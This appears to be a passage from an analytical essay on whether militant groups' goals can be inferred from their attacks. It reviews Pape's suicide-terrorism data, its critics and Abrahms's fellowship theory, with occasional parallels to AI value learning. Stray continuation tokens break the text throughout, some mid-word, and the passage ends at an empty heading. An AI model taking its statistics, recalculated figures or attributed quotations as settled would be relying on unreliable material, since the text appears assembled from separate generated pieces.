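An observer of a militant group could try to copy Shah and colleagues' more successful method by starting with decisions whose purpose is hardly in doubt. Nearly every such group wants to avoid arrest and raise money. The observer could learn how the group plans from its mistakes in these matters, then use that knowledge to infer the goal of its bombings. This works only if the group makes the same kinds of mistake when it plans bombings. A group soon learns whether a hiding place was safe, but it may never find out whether a bombing moved a government closer to a concession. It could therefore be badly mistaken about politics even if it is very good at hiding.

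The alternative is to assume that the demonstrator is close to rational. But the rationality of militant groups is disputed, and assuming it would favour Abrahms's 2008 conclusion from the start.

A list of possible faults is useful if it includes the real fault or one close to it. The faults in these experiments come mostly from psychological research on individuals, but an organisation can also go wrong because its factions bargain, its commanders lie to their superiors or its members compete for status. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that an observer with a badly wrong list may do worse than one who draws no conclusion from the behaviour.

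Even the choice of features can determine which goal is inferred. Asking a language model what a typical person would care about is reasonable when the task involves a cup of coffee. For a suicide attack, the same filter might remove the wish for martyrdom before inference begins. Asking questions would not easily restore it, because a militant leader may gain by misleading the questioner, whereas the robot's teachers wanted to be understood.

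Merker and colleagues' idea of looking for what stays constant is easier to apply to attackers, since it needs only a record of behaviour. A group that always attacks soldiers, but on no regular dates, may care about the target and not the timing, or it may care a great deal about timing but lack enough control over its cells to set the dates.

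## Records of attacks: can patterns of violence show what groups want?

Political scientists infer a militant group's goals from a public record of dates, places, weapons and victims, often with a statement from the group responsible. They cannot give the group a known goal and then check whether they have inferred it correctly. Pape's 2003 article, the best-known attempt to infer goals from such a record, has two weaknesses that are easy to confuse. He did not compare suicide attacks with anything else, and even a good comparison would not have revealed a motive by itself.

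### Why Pape inferred a political goal

Pape searched a database of world news for suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001, leaving out any that a government had ordered, and found 188. All but nine belonged to one of 16 campaigns, which arose from seven disputes: over Lebanon, the West Bank and Gaza, the Tamil areas of Sri Lanka, the Kurdish areas of Turkey, Chechnya, Kashmir, and the American military presence in Saudi Arabia.

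Pape then considered what the record would look like if the groups were irrational or acted from hatred alone. They would announce no political goals, or their goals would keep changing within the same conflict. They would attack at random or in anger after a provocation, regardless of how negotiations were going. Pape found a different pattern. In the spring and early summer of 1995, for example, the Palestinian group Hamas held back from attacks while the Palestine Liberation Organisation negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. In July, Hamas leaders decided that Israel was stalling, and they resumed the bombings until Israel sped up the withdrawal. "Violence is a means, not a goal," said Mahmud al-Zahar, a Hamas leader in Gaza, after the attacks had stopped.

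In all seven disputes, the target state had troops on land the attackers considered their people's homeland. Pape found no campaign aimed mainly at domestic opponents or at a foreign state that had no troops there.

All the target states were also democracies by his criteria, although Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, classed Sri Lanka, Turkey and Russia as only partly free. Pape thinks that militants expect voters to tolerate few casualties and elected governments to avoid the harshest reprisals. His best evidence is that Kurdish groups used suicide attacks against Turkey but never against Iraq, which had treated its Kurds far more brutally. If simple hatred had motivated them, they should have attacked Iraq. The comparison is good, but different Kurdish organisations fought the two governments, and they may have differed in other ways too.

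Pape concluded from these patterns that groups use suicide attacks to make democracies withdraw from territory the groups regard as home. In his book *Dying to Win*, he extended the list to 315 attacks up to 2003 and again held that nearly all of them shared "a specific secular and strategic goal".

### What the coding assumes about motive

Part of this conclusion follows from how Pape coded the attacks. He describes the attacks in a campaign as close together in time, carried out by one group or several cooperating groups, publicly justified by a political goal, and aimed at related targets. If an attack must meet these conditions to count as part of a campaign, campaigns have political goals by definition. Wade and Reiter (2007), in *Does Democracy Matter?*, found no clear rule in Pape's work for assigning attacks to campaigns.

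Pape took the goals mostly from what the groups announced, and his two tables don't always agree. One gives the PKK's aim in 1996 as Kurdish autonomy, the other as the withdrawal of Turkish forces. The first table also describes four Hamas attacks in 1996 as retaliation for an assassination, and six PKK attacks in 1999 as an attempt to free a jailed leader. Yet Pape writes that removing foreign troops was a major objective of every campaign. He could reasonably answer that these attacks were episodes in longer wars over territory, but that would mean he inferred the goal from the war rather than from the attacks.

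Al-Qaeda is the hardest case for Pape's occupation hypothesis. American troops were in Saudi Arabia with the government's permission, and Pape accepts that the country was not under military occupation as such. He includes al-Qaeda because it wanted those troops to leave. In a later statement, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, he extends his hypothesis to "the terrorists' perception that territory they prize is under occupation". Henne (2013), in *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture*, objects that "occupation" then covers invasions, separatist conflicts, invited troops and sympathy with occupied people elsewhere, making the term too broad to explain anything.

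The recorded target of an attack can also depend on the coder's theory. Wade and Reiter question why Pape coded al-Qaeda's attacks on a Tunisian synagogue in 2002 and a housing complex for Arabs in Riyadh in 2003 as attacks on America. The problem grew after the invasion of Iraq. *Cutting the Fuse*, a later book by Pape and James Feldman, reports 1,833 suicide attacks from 2004 to 2009, of which 92 per cent "can be seen as anti-American", according to a review in Foreign Policy In Focus. Most took place in Iraq and Afghanistan. A bomb that kills Iraqis in a Baghdad market may be meant to make the occupation fail or to kill members of a rival sect, and a coder who classifies it as either has already decided what the bombers wanted.

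The timing of attacks is stronger evidence, because a coder can record a date without guessing at a motive. In 1994, Hamas announced a series of five attacks as revenge for Goldstein's massacre in Hebron. After two of them, Israel agreed to withdraw from Gaza sooner than expected, and Hamas cancelled the other three. Leaders who wanted only revenge, or only to wreck the peace talks, would have had little reason to stop there. The cancellation suggests that Hamas's leaders weighed political consequences, though Pape accepts that they may also have wanted retaliation, local support or an end to the talks.

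### The missing comparison

Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) objected in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that Pape's list contains only suicide attacks. This objection would hold even if he had coded every motive correctly. By their count, 178 of the 188 attacks were attempts to end an occupation, so a suicide attack had this aim with probability 94.7 per cent. But Pape also warned that occupying more countries could increase the number of terrorists. To support that warning, he needed to know how likely attackers are to use suicide tactics when resisting an occupation, and how likely they are to do so otherwise.

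Let *S* mean that an attack is a suicide attack, and *O* that its aim is to force a state out of the attackers' homeland. The difference that matters is the attributable risk,

AR = P(*S* | *O*) − P(*S* | not *O*).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, turns this into

AR = P(*S*)[P(*O* | *S*) − P(*O*)] / (P(*O*)[1 − P(*O*)]).

Pape's article supplies two of these quantities. It reports 4,155 terrorist incidents in the period, so P(*S*) is 188/4,155, or 4.5 per cent (Pape prints 3 per cent). P(*O* | *S*) is 94.7 per cent. But P(*O*) depends on the aims of the 3,967 non-suicide attacks, which Pape did not code.

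Ashworth and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest possible values. If every non-suicide attack was aimed at ending an occupation, 4,145 attacks had that aim, of which 178 were suicide attacks, and the remaining ten attacks were all suicide attacks. Occupation would then make suicide tactics much less likely. If none of the non-suicide attacks had that aim, occupation would make suicide tactics almost certain. The table adds two values in between.

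| Share of non-suicide attacks aimed at ending an occupation | Suicide attacks among those with that aim | Suicide attacks among all others | Attributable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.3% | 100% | −0.957 |
| 94.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Half | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.077 |
| None | 100% | 0.3% | 0.997 |

The published range for the attributable risk is −0.957 to 0.944, but the upper limit should be 1 − 10/3,977, which is 0.997. The error probably arose from using 188 in place of 178 when calculating P(*O*), which gives exactly 0.944. The published range for the relative risk, which divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, is also slightly off. It is 0.036 to 379, but the counts give 0.043 to 398. Ashworth and colleagues did not correct either range in their later rejoinder. Correcting the upper limit helps their argument, if anything, because it widens the range of the attributable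 risk.

The extremes are hard to believe, however. The association is positive as long as fewer than 94.7 per cent of ordinary terrorist attacks were aimed at ending an occupation. The share was very likely lower than that, since the groups behind such attacks included Italy's Red Brigades and Colombia's FARC, which wanted revolutions at home. This modest outside knowledge is enough to accept that the motive and the tactic go together, but Pape's data still provide almost no information about how strongly.

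The same problem affects Pape's use of the Tamil Tigers as evidence against a religious explanation. Ashworth and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which religious extremists use only suicide attacks but are a small minority of militants. For example, five religious groups might each carry out ten attacks, all of them suicide attacks, while 95 other groups each carry out 20 attacks, including one suicide attack. Non-religious groups would then account for 95 of the 145 suicide attacks, even though religious groups were 20 times as likely to use the method in any given attack. The Tigers prove that a group need not be religious to use suicide attacks, but not that religion makes no difference. Ashworth and colleagues calculate that Pape's data are consistent with an attributable risk for religious extremism anywhere from about −0.97 to 0.98.

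Even complete data on terrorism would leave out groups with similar grievances that never turned to terrorism, as Ashworth and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger problem for inferring goals is that they define *O* by the motive for the attack, so to fill the gap, someone would have to decide what the attackers wanted in 3,967 bombings, shootings and hijackings. They take each group's goal as given and use the formula to study its tactics.

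### Pape's reply and the rejoinder

Ashworth and colleagues accused Pape of sampling on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. In *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Pape called this "simply wrong". He argued that he had collected every suicide attack and that "there is no such thing as sample bias in collecting a universe" (quoted in the blog post *How (not) to study suicide terrorism*, 2021). He admitted that leaving out campaigns that never happened limited what he could claim, but maintained that his data supported the claims he had made.

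Ashworth and colleagues have the stronger argument, because even a complete list of suicide attacks contains no cases without suicide attacks for comparison. They never claimed that the attacks Pape studied were unrepresentative of suicide attacks.

Pape also made a statistical argument in a letter to the *Chicago Maroon*, his university's student newspaper. He wrote that all 16 campaigns were associated with occupation, and that if occupation were a coin flip this would happen less than once in 55,000 trials. (The exact figure is once in 65,536.) He repeated the argument in his 2008 reply. In a rejoinder that August, Ashworth and colleagues imagined a medical examiner who finds that all 16 people who died in a town last week had drunk water, and who uses the same calculation to conclude that water is linked to death.

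The result depends on how common it is for violent conflicts to involve a group that feels occupied. If nine in ten do, all 16 campaigns would do so by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The campaigns are also not independent, since they come from only seven disputes. If half of violent conflicts involve such a group, all seven disputes would do so by chance one time in 128.

Pape's other defence was that occupation appears to be a necessary condition for suicide terrorism. One reader who commented on Henne's article thought critics had dismissed this too quickly. The reader correctly argued that a researcher needs to examine only suicide campaigns to test whether they ever happen without occupation. But as Ashworth and colleagues note, leaving the house is a necessary condition for being hit by a bus and still no reason to stay indoors, so a necessary condition can be nearly useless for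 policy.

They also doubt that the condition is necessary. A researcher who applied Pape's method in 1986 would have found that Hezbollah had carried out every suicide attack since 1980 except one by an unidentified group in Beirut. Shiite extremism would have looked like a necessary condition until the Tamil Tigers carried out their first suicide attack in 1987. By 2003 there were also exceptions to the occupation condition, including attacks in Pakistan, which was neither a democracy nor under foreign occupation. In July, three men attacked a Shiite mosque in Quetta, and in December a bomber tried to ram President Musharraf's motorcade. The Global Terrorism Database listed another 48 suicide attacks in Pakistan by the time of the rejoinder.

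A defender of Pape could say that the attackers saw Pakistan's government as an American puppet. But if that is enough to make a country occupied, many more places should count. American troops were in Germany, Japan and South Korea throughout the period, yet Pape's book lists none of these countries as occupied. Pape might correctly reply that few people there feel occupied. But researchers learn who feels occupied partly from who attacks, so they cannot then use that feeling to explain the attacks.

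Terrorism researcher Assaf Moghadam had already challenged the claim on other grounds. His *Suicide Terrorism, Occupation, and the Globalization of Martyrdom* (2006) describes a newer, globalised pattern of suicide attacks alongside the local campaigns that Pape has in mind, with examples from Indonesia, Jordan, Iraq, Tunisia, Britain and the United States. Iraq is a poor example because it was under occupation at the time. The others are hard to explain with a theory about people defending their homeland, unless the theory also covers people who fight for someone else's homeland.

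### Comparisons that include places without suicide attacks

Pape was right that his critics' first article ignored the extra work in his book, which listed 58 occupations by democracies from 1980 to 2003, nine of which led to suicide campaigns. According to Wade and Reiter, 14 of the 58 involved both a rebellion and a religious difference between occupier and occupied, and seven of these led to suicide campaigns. Only two of the other 44 did, and those campaigns were by the PKK and al-Qaeda. This comparison suggests that religious difference matters when combined with rebellion, but it includes only occupations, so it cannot show whether occupation itself makes suicide attacks more likely.

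The list is also uneven. Fifty-six of the 58 cases are minorities within a state, and Wade and Reiter could not work out why Pape included some and not others. France, for example, has five minorities in the database he used, but he counted only the Basques and the Corsicans. He listed the United States and France as occupiers of Lebanon in the early 1980s, but not Italy, which had sent as many troops as the United States.

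Wade and Reiter's test covers every state in every year from 1980 to 2003, about 3,600 country-years. In 98 per cent of these, the country was not the target of any suicide attack. As a rough measure of perceived occupation, they counted each country's religiously distinct minorities that faced discrimination or had mobilised politically. In a free state, having four such minorities rather than one raised the estimated chance of being a target in a given year from 0.35 to 0.59 per cent, and they advise great caution about even this small effect. Being a democracy made no consistent difference by itself.

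Other factors mattered more. A country with a population two standard deviations above the average had an estimated risk of 2.98 per cent, compared with 0.46 per cent for one of average population. Wade and Reiter also report an increase from 0.37 to 10.7 per cent for countries with a Muslim majority, which would be far larger than any other effect. However, their coefficient of 1.08 implies a risk of about 1.1 per cent, so the decimal point in 10.7 is probably misplaced.

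Counting minorities may miss what Pape had in mind, since a group can suffer discrimination without feeling occupied, and Wade and Reiter did not count foreign troops. Studies that measured foreign occupation more directly have come closer to his view. *A supply-side view of suicide terrorism* (2008) found that occupation predicts suicide attacks, though democracies were no more likely than other states to be targets. In *Do Foreign Occupations Cause Suicide Attacks?*, Collard-Wexler, Pischedda and Smith (2014) separated foreign occupations from "domestic occupations", in which a group seeks independence or autonomy from its own state, and found a strong and consistent effect only for foreign occupations.

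This supports Pape's warning about invading other countries but weakens his evidence for it. About half of the attacks in his 16 campaigns came from the Tamil, Kurdish, Chechen and Kashmiri conflicts, which are domestic occupations by the same definition.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, compared groups instead of countries and found no relationship between occupation and suicide bombing once he included groups that never adopted it. In a comment on Henne's article, he wrote that most terrorist groups felt occupied but did not use suicide attacks, and that "Occupation predicts resistance to occupation, not suicide bombing." Younger organisations, more flexible ones and those with links to religious networks were more likely to take up suicide bombing. His result and that of Collard-Wexler and colleagues can both be true. If nearly every militant group feels occupied, that feeling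 cannot explain why only some use suicide attacks, but the arrival of a foreign army still might.

### What a correlation leaves open

Choi and Piazza (2017), in *Foreign Military Interventions and Suicide Attacks*, offer three reasons why foreign occupation might make suicide attacks more likely. Foreign troops may provoke a nationalist backlash that makes extreme methods acceptable. They may provide more and better targets. Or they may strengthen the local government and its defences so much that insurgents need suicide bombers to reach anything worth attacking.

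In data on 138 countries from 1981 to 2005, Choi and Piazza found that interventions increased suicide attacks only when they supported the government and involved larger numbers of ground troops. They think this favours the explanation based on stronger defences. Collard-Wexler and colleagues also favour that explanation, arguing that suicide attacks become worthwhile when targets are well defended but still within reach.

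*Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* tested that idea on 22,000 to 170,000 individual attacks from 1970 to 2016, depending on the test. Militants used suicide attacks more often against well-defended targets, and succeeded more often when they did. The pattern held for attacks on a country's own armed forces as well as on foreign ones, so foreign intervention does not explain it.

If this explanation is correct, the choice of a suicide attack is better evidence of the target's defences than of the group's goal, because getting a bomb past a guarded gate is equally hard whether the group wants territory, revenge or glory.

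Better data on where attacks happen would not change this. Imagine that a lottery places 100 of 200 regions under foreign occupation, so nothing else can explain a difference between the two halves. Suicide campaigns begin in 20 of the occupied regions and two of the others. Occupation has then clearly caused suicide campaigns. But the groups may want the troops to leave, to avenge relatives the troops killed, or to win recruits angered by the occupation. Each of these goals would produce campaigns mostly in the occupied regions, so data from more regions would not help to tell them apart.

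A change in circumstances might help reveal what a group wants. If the occupier credibly promises to leave within a year, a group that wants the troops out has good reason to stop attacking. A group that wants revenge still has a year to take it, and one that wants recruits may attack more often so that it can claim credit for the withdrawal. But the observer has to assume that the leaders believe the promise and control their members. Otherwise, continued bombing could mean that the group wants revenge, or that it wants the troops out but expects the occupier to break its word.

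### Coding goals separately from tactics

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by recording a group's goals from a source other than its violence. *Extremism and Terrorism* (2024) does this for rebels in civil wars from 1970 to 2013, using the Rebel Extremism Dataset, which Joyce and Fortna compiled for the purpose. It defines extremism as the distance between a group's stated goals and the political status quo at the start of the conflict. Rebels who want to turn a secular state into a religious one count as extreme, while those who only want to replace the president count as moderate, however many people they kill. The African National Congress counts as extreme because it wanted to end apartheid. The article measures deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians using a separate dataset of 409 rebel groups.

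The separation matters because people often call a group extremist based on its attacks and then explain the attacks by its extremism. A goal inferred this way will always fit the tactic, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair always fits because it rewards whatever the demonstrator does. When evidence about the goal and evidence about the tactic come from different sources, a researcher can discover that the goal and the tactic are unrelated.

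In some conflicts, rebels' aims were related to whether they used terrorism. Rebels who wanted independence were no more likely to use it than those who wanted only autonomy. Among groups fighting for control of the central government, those that wanted to change the state's ideology were nearly 22 per cent more likely to use terrorism than those that did not, although they did not clearly kill more people with it. Groups that wanted to overturn the balance of power between ethnic or other identity groups did kill more. So when rebels fighting for control of the state bomb a market, there is some reason to suspect that they want to transform it, but a bombing by separatists gives no indication of whether they would settle for autonomy.

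*Extremism and Terrorism* suggests that separatists limit attacks on civilians because such attacks put at risk the recognition a new country needs from other governments. The data cannot show whether this pressure cancels out a tendency for extreme goals to produce terrorism or whether there is no such tendency in these conflicts. If the suggestion is right, groups with very ambitious goals may choose restraint for strategic reasons, and an observer who judged those goals by the groups' tactics would wrongly think them moderate.

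The article presents its result on separatists as evidence against Pape, but the test is indirect. It covers all indiscriminate terrorism, not suicide attacks in particular. It also compares independence with autonomy, though Pape treats both as resistance to occupation, and it leaves out groups that never fought a civil war.

The dataset still depends on what groups say they want. Rebels may demand more than they expect to get, because they know they will have to compromise, or less than they want, to seem reasonable. *Extremism and Terrorism* acknowledges both possibilities, but uses stated goals because inferring goals from behaviour would bring back the circularity. Declared goals can also change during a war, and the dataset records only those at the start. It lists the PKK as wanting an independent state, whereas Pape's table of campaigns gives its aim in 1996 as autonomy. Both entries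 could be accurate for their dates, and the PKK could have come to want less or learned to ask for less.

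## Records of what campaigns achieved: does failure show different goals?

An observer who distrusts what groups say about their aims can look at what they achieve. If a group declares the same aim for thirty years, gets no closer to it and never changes its methods, it may want something else. Abrahms made this argument about terrorist groups in general. It requires evidence that their violence fails and a reason to blame the failure on their goals instead of their judgement, discipline or lack of better options, but the evidence is a good deal stronger than the reason.

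### Six victories in eleven campaigns

Pape counted eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and found that the target state made significant policy changes in six of them, a success rate of about half, which he called remarkable. Abrahms objected in 2006 that the sample covered very few governments. Ten of the eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and six of those were against Israel.

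He also thought Pape treated minor concessions as victories. Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167 per cent over the period. Pape counted Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in October 1997 as another, although Israel went on imprisoning and assassinating Palestinian militants throughout the peace process.

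Pape looked for any significant concession, while Abrahms looked at whether a group had obtained what it was fighting for. A militant leader deciding whether to continue would probably care about both. Yassin's release was a gain for his followers even though the occupation went on, and a series of such gains can keep a politically motivated group going for years without bringing it near its main aim.

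### Forty-two aims, three achieved

For his own count, Abrahms took all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He found 42 policy aims in standard descriptions of these groups, such as a database kept by the RAND research institute, and rated the success of each as total, partial, limited or none. His rules favoured the groups. He counted partial successes as successes, and included anything a group had gained before 2001. He credited every success to terrorism, even where a peace process might have produced it, and did not lower a group's rating for provoking reprisals that set its cause back.

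Abrahms counts only three aims as full successes: Hezbollah drove the multinational peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israel out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers controlled Sri Lanka's northern and eastern coasts from 1990. The success rate is 7 per cent, or 17 per cent if limited successes are included. Abrahms compares this with economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation but succeeded 34 per cent of the time in the study he considers most authoritative.

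Groups achieved three of their eight territorial aims, but none transformed a state's political system or destroyed its society. The groups behind all three successes attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilian ones. Abrahms considers this choice of targets decisive, because he thinks that people whose civilians are under attack assume the attackers want to destroy them. He reports the results for aims and targets separately, but readers can combine them using his list of groups.

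| Type of aim | Achieved by groups that mainly attacked military or diplomatic targets | Achieved by groups that mainly attacked civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Winning territory or expelling foreign troops | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Transforming a state's political system or destroying its society | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 |
| Other, such as breaking an alliance between two states | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |

Combined like this, the results make the choice of target look less decisive. Groups that mainly attacked civilians had 28 aims, and 25 were of kinds that no group in the study achieved by any method. Only the eight territorial aims allow a fair comparison, and two groups achieved all the successes among them. If three successes fell at random among those eight aims, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that all three went to the groups that attacked military targets.

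Abrahms used an official list so that famous victories would not inflate the success rate. But the list is biased toward failure, because it contains only groups still active in 2001 or later. Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN), which bombed civilians during its war against France and took power in 1962, could not have appeared on it. Seven of the 42 aims are the destruction of Israel, so the aims are not independent.

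### Comparisons with rebels who avoided terrorism

Larger samples give similar figures. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND found that 4 per cent of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained what they demanded, and Audrey Cronin later put the share below 5 per cent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen quotes Abrahms's summary of both results in the essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*.

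Weak groups with ambitious demands might fail whatever method they used, so a low success rate alone does not show that a method is ineffective. Fortna (2015), in *Do Terrorists Win?*, therefore compared rebels in civil wars who used terrorism with rebels who did not, controlling for factors that might affect both the choice of terrorism and the outcome of the war. Wars involving terrorism lasted longer, and the rebels who used it were generally less likely to achieve their larger political objectives. Terrorism may have been less of a disadvantage against democracies, but even there the groups that used it did not win.

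The political scientist Peter Krause suspected that groups fail because they are weak, not because of their tactics. Abrahms (2013) replied that many studies had controlled for groups' size, age, outside support and use of suicide attacks, and had still found that terrorism lowers the chance of concessions. But these controls cover only what researchers can measure. A group that turns to terrorism because its leaders can see their support collapsing may look as strong in the data as a group whose leaders see no such threat.

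However, there is evidence that terrorism can win smaller gains. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas found that rebels in African civil wars were more likely to get a place in negotiations, and received more concessions, when they carried out more terrorist attacks. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, in *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), compared parts of Israel that suffered different numbers of attacks between 1988 and 2006. Attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, although attacks beyond a certain number had the opposite effect. Attacks also won votes for right-wing parties, but those parties had themselves moved towards concessions. This complicates Abrahms's argument that attacks make concessions less likely by strengthening hardliners such as Israel's Likud party.

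A leader who watched for such gains would have some reason to carry on, even if the group never achieved its main aims. The studies mostly agree that terrorism seldom achieves those aims, but they don't rule out other political gains.

### From failure to a different goal

In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms breaks the strategic model into three assumptions: terrorists have fairly stable and consistent political preferences, they weigh the likely political results of at least their most obvious options, and they choose terrorism when they expect a better political return from it than from any alternative. He then describes seven common tendencies of terrorist groups, which he calls puzzles because they seem to contradict these assumptions.

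He concludes that either terrorists are irrational or the strategic model is wrong about what they want. He decides that the model is wrong, because psychiatric studies find that terrorists are mostly normal people. He compares his method to revealed preference, in which economists infer what people value from what they choose. By this reasoning, if groups regularly sacrifice their political agenda to keep the organisation going, their members must value the organisation more than the agenda.

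The psychiatric studies are not strong enough to support this step. They rule out mental illness as a general explanation, but mentally healthy people also buy lottery tickets, keep failing businesses open and stick to methods that worked for someone else. Abrahms explained in 2006 that he was testing only substantive rationality, so militants could still be procedurally rational and mistaken. The later choice between irrationality and different goals omits this possibility.

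He later came to distrust stated aims without any new record of outcomes. *What Terrorists Really Want* cites the same study of 28 groups, and gives their success rate as zero because it counts only what they achieved by attacking civilians.

In value-learning terms, which Abrahms does not use, the two articles explain much the same record with different planner–reward pairs, and no list of failures can decide between them. The record favours the second pair, a rational planner with the goal of fellowship, only if we also assume that sane people do not persist in a mistake for decades. Any better support for that pair has to come from the other puzzles, most of which concern groups' choices rather than their results.

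### How much the seven puzzles prove

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) welcome Abrahms's critique but think he goes too far in rejecting the strategic model. They argue that a strategic account can explain all seven puzzles if researchers look inside the group, particularly at how its leaders relate to their constituents. An attack that makes no sense as a message to the enemy may still help the group keep its supporters.

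The first is the poor record of success, and the studies of outcomes have already shown that it reveals little about goals. Anonymity is not much stronger evidence. According to *What Terrorists Really Want*, unknown perpetrators carried out 64 per cent of terrorist attacks after 1968, and three in four attacks after September 2001 went unclaimed. Abrahms argues that a government cannot give in to demands it has not received. But a government that faces a single insurgency on its own soil rarely needs a claim of responsibility to know who planted a bomb, or why. Leaders may also keep quiet about an attack that killed the wrong people, since they would lose support by claiming it. Abrahms's argument is stronger for Iraq, where American forces often could not tell Sunni from Shiite attacks.

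Abrahms also denies that groups turn to terrorism as a last resort. Countries with more freedom of expression and association have more terrorist organisations, and a study of Italy from 1966 to 1973 found that violence was part of the protests from the start. However, standing for election is not much of an alternative for a Marxist cell that could expect a few hundred votes. It is harder to explain why groups sabotage elections in which they would have made large gains, as Abrahms says Sunni militants in Iraq did.

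Some groups keep changing their political platforms. The French group Action Directe moved from opposing Israel to opposing nuclear energy and the Catholic Church. The Abu Nidal Organisation attacked Syria repeatedly in the 1980s and then, almost overnight, began working for it. These cases are good evidence that stated aims can be a poor guide to a group's goals, but not that its members want fellowship in particular. A group that changes sides may want money or a government's protection. Abrahms also quotes members of al-Qaeda who complained that its objectives "shift with the wind", though members who only wanted company would have had little reason to complain.

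Groups with the same declared cause often attack one another. In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers tried to destroy the other Tamil organisations instead of fighting the government, and early in the Algerian War the FLN and its rival, the MNA, mainly fought each other. Abrahms considers the reply that the Algerian groups were fighting over the country's future, and answers with the historian Benjamin Stora's view that they did not disagree about what kind of society it should be. They could still disagree about who would govern it. In *Fratricidal Rebels*, Hafez (2017) discusses competition for power and resources as one reason rebels kill each other, and contrasts it with the effects of ideological extremity. Neither explanation involves rebels giving up the war against the state. The examples are also awkward for Abrahms because the FLN went on to rule Algeria and the Tigers account for one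 of the three successes in his 2006 study.

The refusal to compromise is stronger evidence. In January 2001 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, offered the Palestinians Gaza and most of the West Bank, and the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades responded with a wave of attacks. Abrahms says the Brigades' stated goal was a Palestinian state in exactly those territories, so they were rejecting most of what they said they wanted. But in 2006 Abrahms had written that the Brigades "routinely" contradicted themselves about whether they wanted such a state or the destruction of Israel. If they wanted Israel destroyed, the offer would have given them much less of what they wanted.

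Even a group that likes the terms may doubt that the other side will keep to them. A government can take back a concession once the militants have handed in their weapons, when they may be too weak to resist. Abrahms answers a different objection, that some goals cannot be divided, by saying that negotiators can nearly always find something to trade, but this doesn't help if nobody trusts the trade. In the Middle East Quarterly, he draws on Cronin's finding that most terrorist groups choose not to negotiate at all because, in her words, "organizational survival overshadows the [stated] cause". An observer would have to know what the leaders expected after a settlement to tell whether they refused for this reason or out of ordinary mistrust.

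Finally, some groups carry on after their cause has gone. *What Terrorists Really Want* treats Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000 as the achievement of Hezbollah's stated goal, yet Hezbollah stayed armed. But the 2006 list also gives the destruction of Israel as one of Hezbollah's aims, so by that coding it still had a political reason to fight. West Germany's Red Army Faction is a much better example. Its members were "aggravated" when the Vietnam War ended, because they had lost their revolutionary subject, and they quickly took up the Palestinian cause. They seem to have wanted to go on being revolutionaries more than they wanted any particular revolution. However, someone who believed in world revolution could see Vietnam and Palestine as parts of the same struggle.

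### Survival and fellowship

Abrahms takes his explanation from organisation theory. In the 1930s the business executive Chester Barnard argued that people mostly join organisations for personal rewards rather than to serve the official goals. He called the most important reward the "condition of communion", the sense of solidarity that comes from belonging. An organisation whose members feel this way will try to preserve itself even at the expense of its official purpose. *What Terrorists Really Want* finds that all seven tendencies help terrorist groups survive, and concludes that members value fellowship most.

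However, survival is useful for almost any purpose. A group that hopes to win territory in twenty years has to last that long, and a commander who enjoys power or lives on the group's money also needs it to last. Some of the seven tendencies also fit rather badly with fellowship as the goal. Wars against rival groups get comrades killed, and turning down a peace offer puts the survivors at further risk. People who valued one another's company above all else might well accept an amnesty and stay together as civilians.

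In *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier summarizes Abrahms's reasoning: "It's not that they're ineffective; it's that they have a different goal." On this reasoning, the habits help keep the group together, so keeping it together must be the goal. This infers what the actor intended from what the act brought about. In *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Abrahms calls the same kind of inference a common conceptual error when the victims of terrorism make it.

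Some evidence for the fellowship theory doesn't depend on this reasoning. *What Terrorists Really Want* cites interviews with 1,100 Turkish terrorists, who were ten times more likely to say they joined because their friends were members than because of the group's ideology. In a study of 516 detainees at Guantánamo Bay, knowing a member of al-Qaeda predicted turning to terrorism better than believing in jihad did. Some leaders could not describe the society they were fighting for, and the founder of the Red Army Faction said this was not the group's concern.

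Having a friend in the group may explain how people join better than why. Many people find a job through a friend but still want the wages. A secret organisation also has good reason to admit only people whom a member can vouch for, whatever those people want. The Turkish answers are more direct evidence about motives because they concern reasons, but they only cover reasons for joining, and a person who joined for company may later come to care about the cause. Abrahms reports in a footnote that leaders may prefer to use suicide attackers with no previous connection to the organisation or its cause, which would help to explain why the attackers often seem uninterested in politics. But a recruit who has no comrades in the group when the leaders choose him is a poor example of someone who joined to be with friends.

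Abrahms also points to the Red Brigades in Italy, which fell apart after the government shortened prison sentences for members who informed on the others. He describes this as the only clear counterterrorism success since the late 1960s, and credits it to members losing trust in one another. They did lose trust, but the informers also told the police where to find people, and a group devoted entirely to politics would have had trouble surviving that as well.

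By 2013 Abrahms had weakened part of his own case. His 2008 article says terrorism tends to bring in recruits and raise morale even when it fails politically. In his reply to Krause, he asks why groups that use terrorism have so few members if it attracts supporters, and finds little evidence that attacking civilians helps groups politically or organisationally. Members of a small group can still be close, so fellowship remains a possible motive. But if political failure shows that members didn't really want political success, organisational failure should also show that they didn't want a thriving organisation. Abrahms instead recommends further research into "where the utility of terrorism resides", which assumes that it is useful for something.

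### A stronger version of the inference

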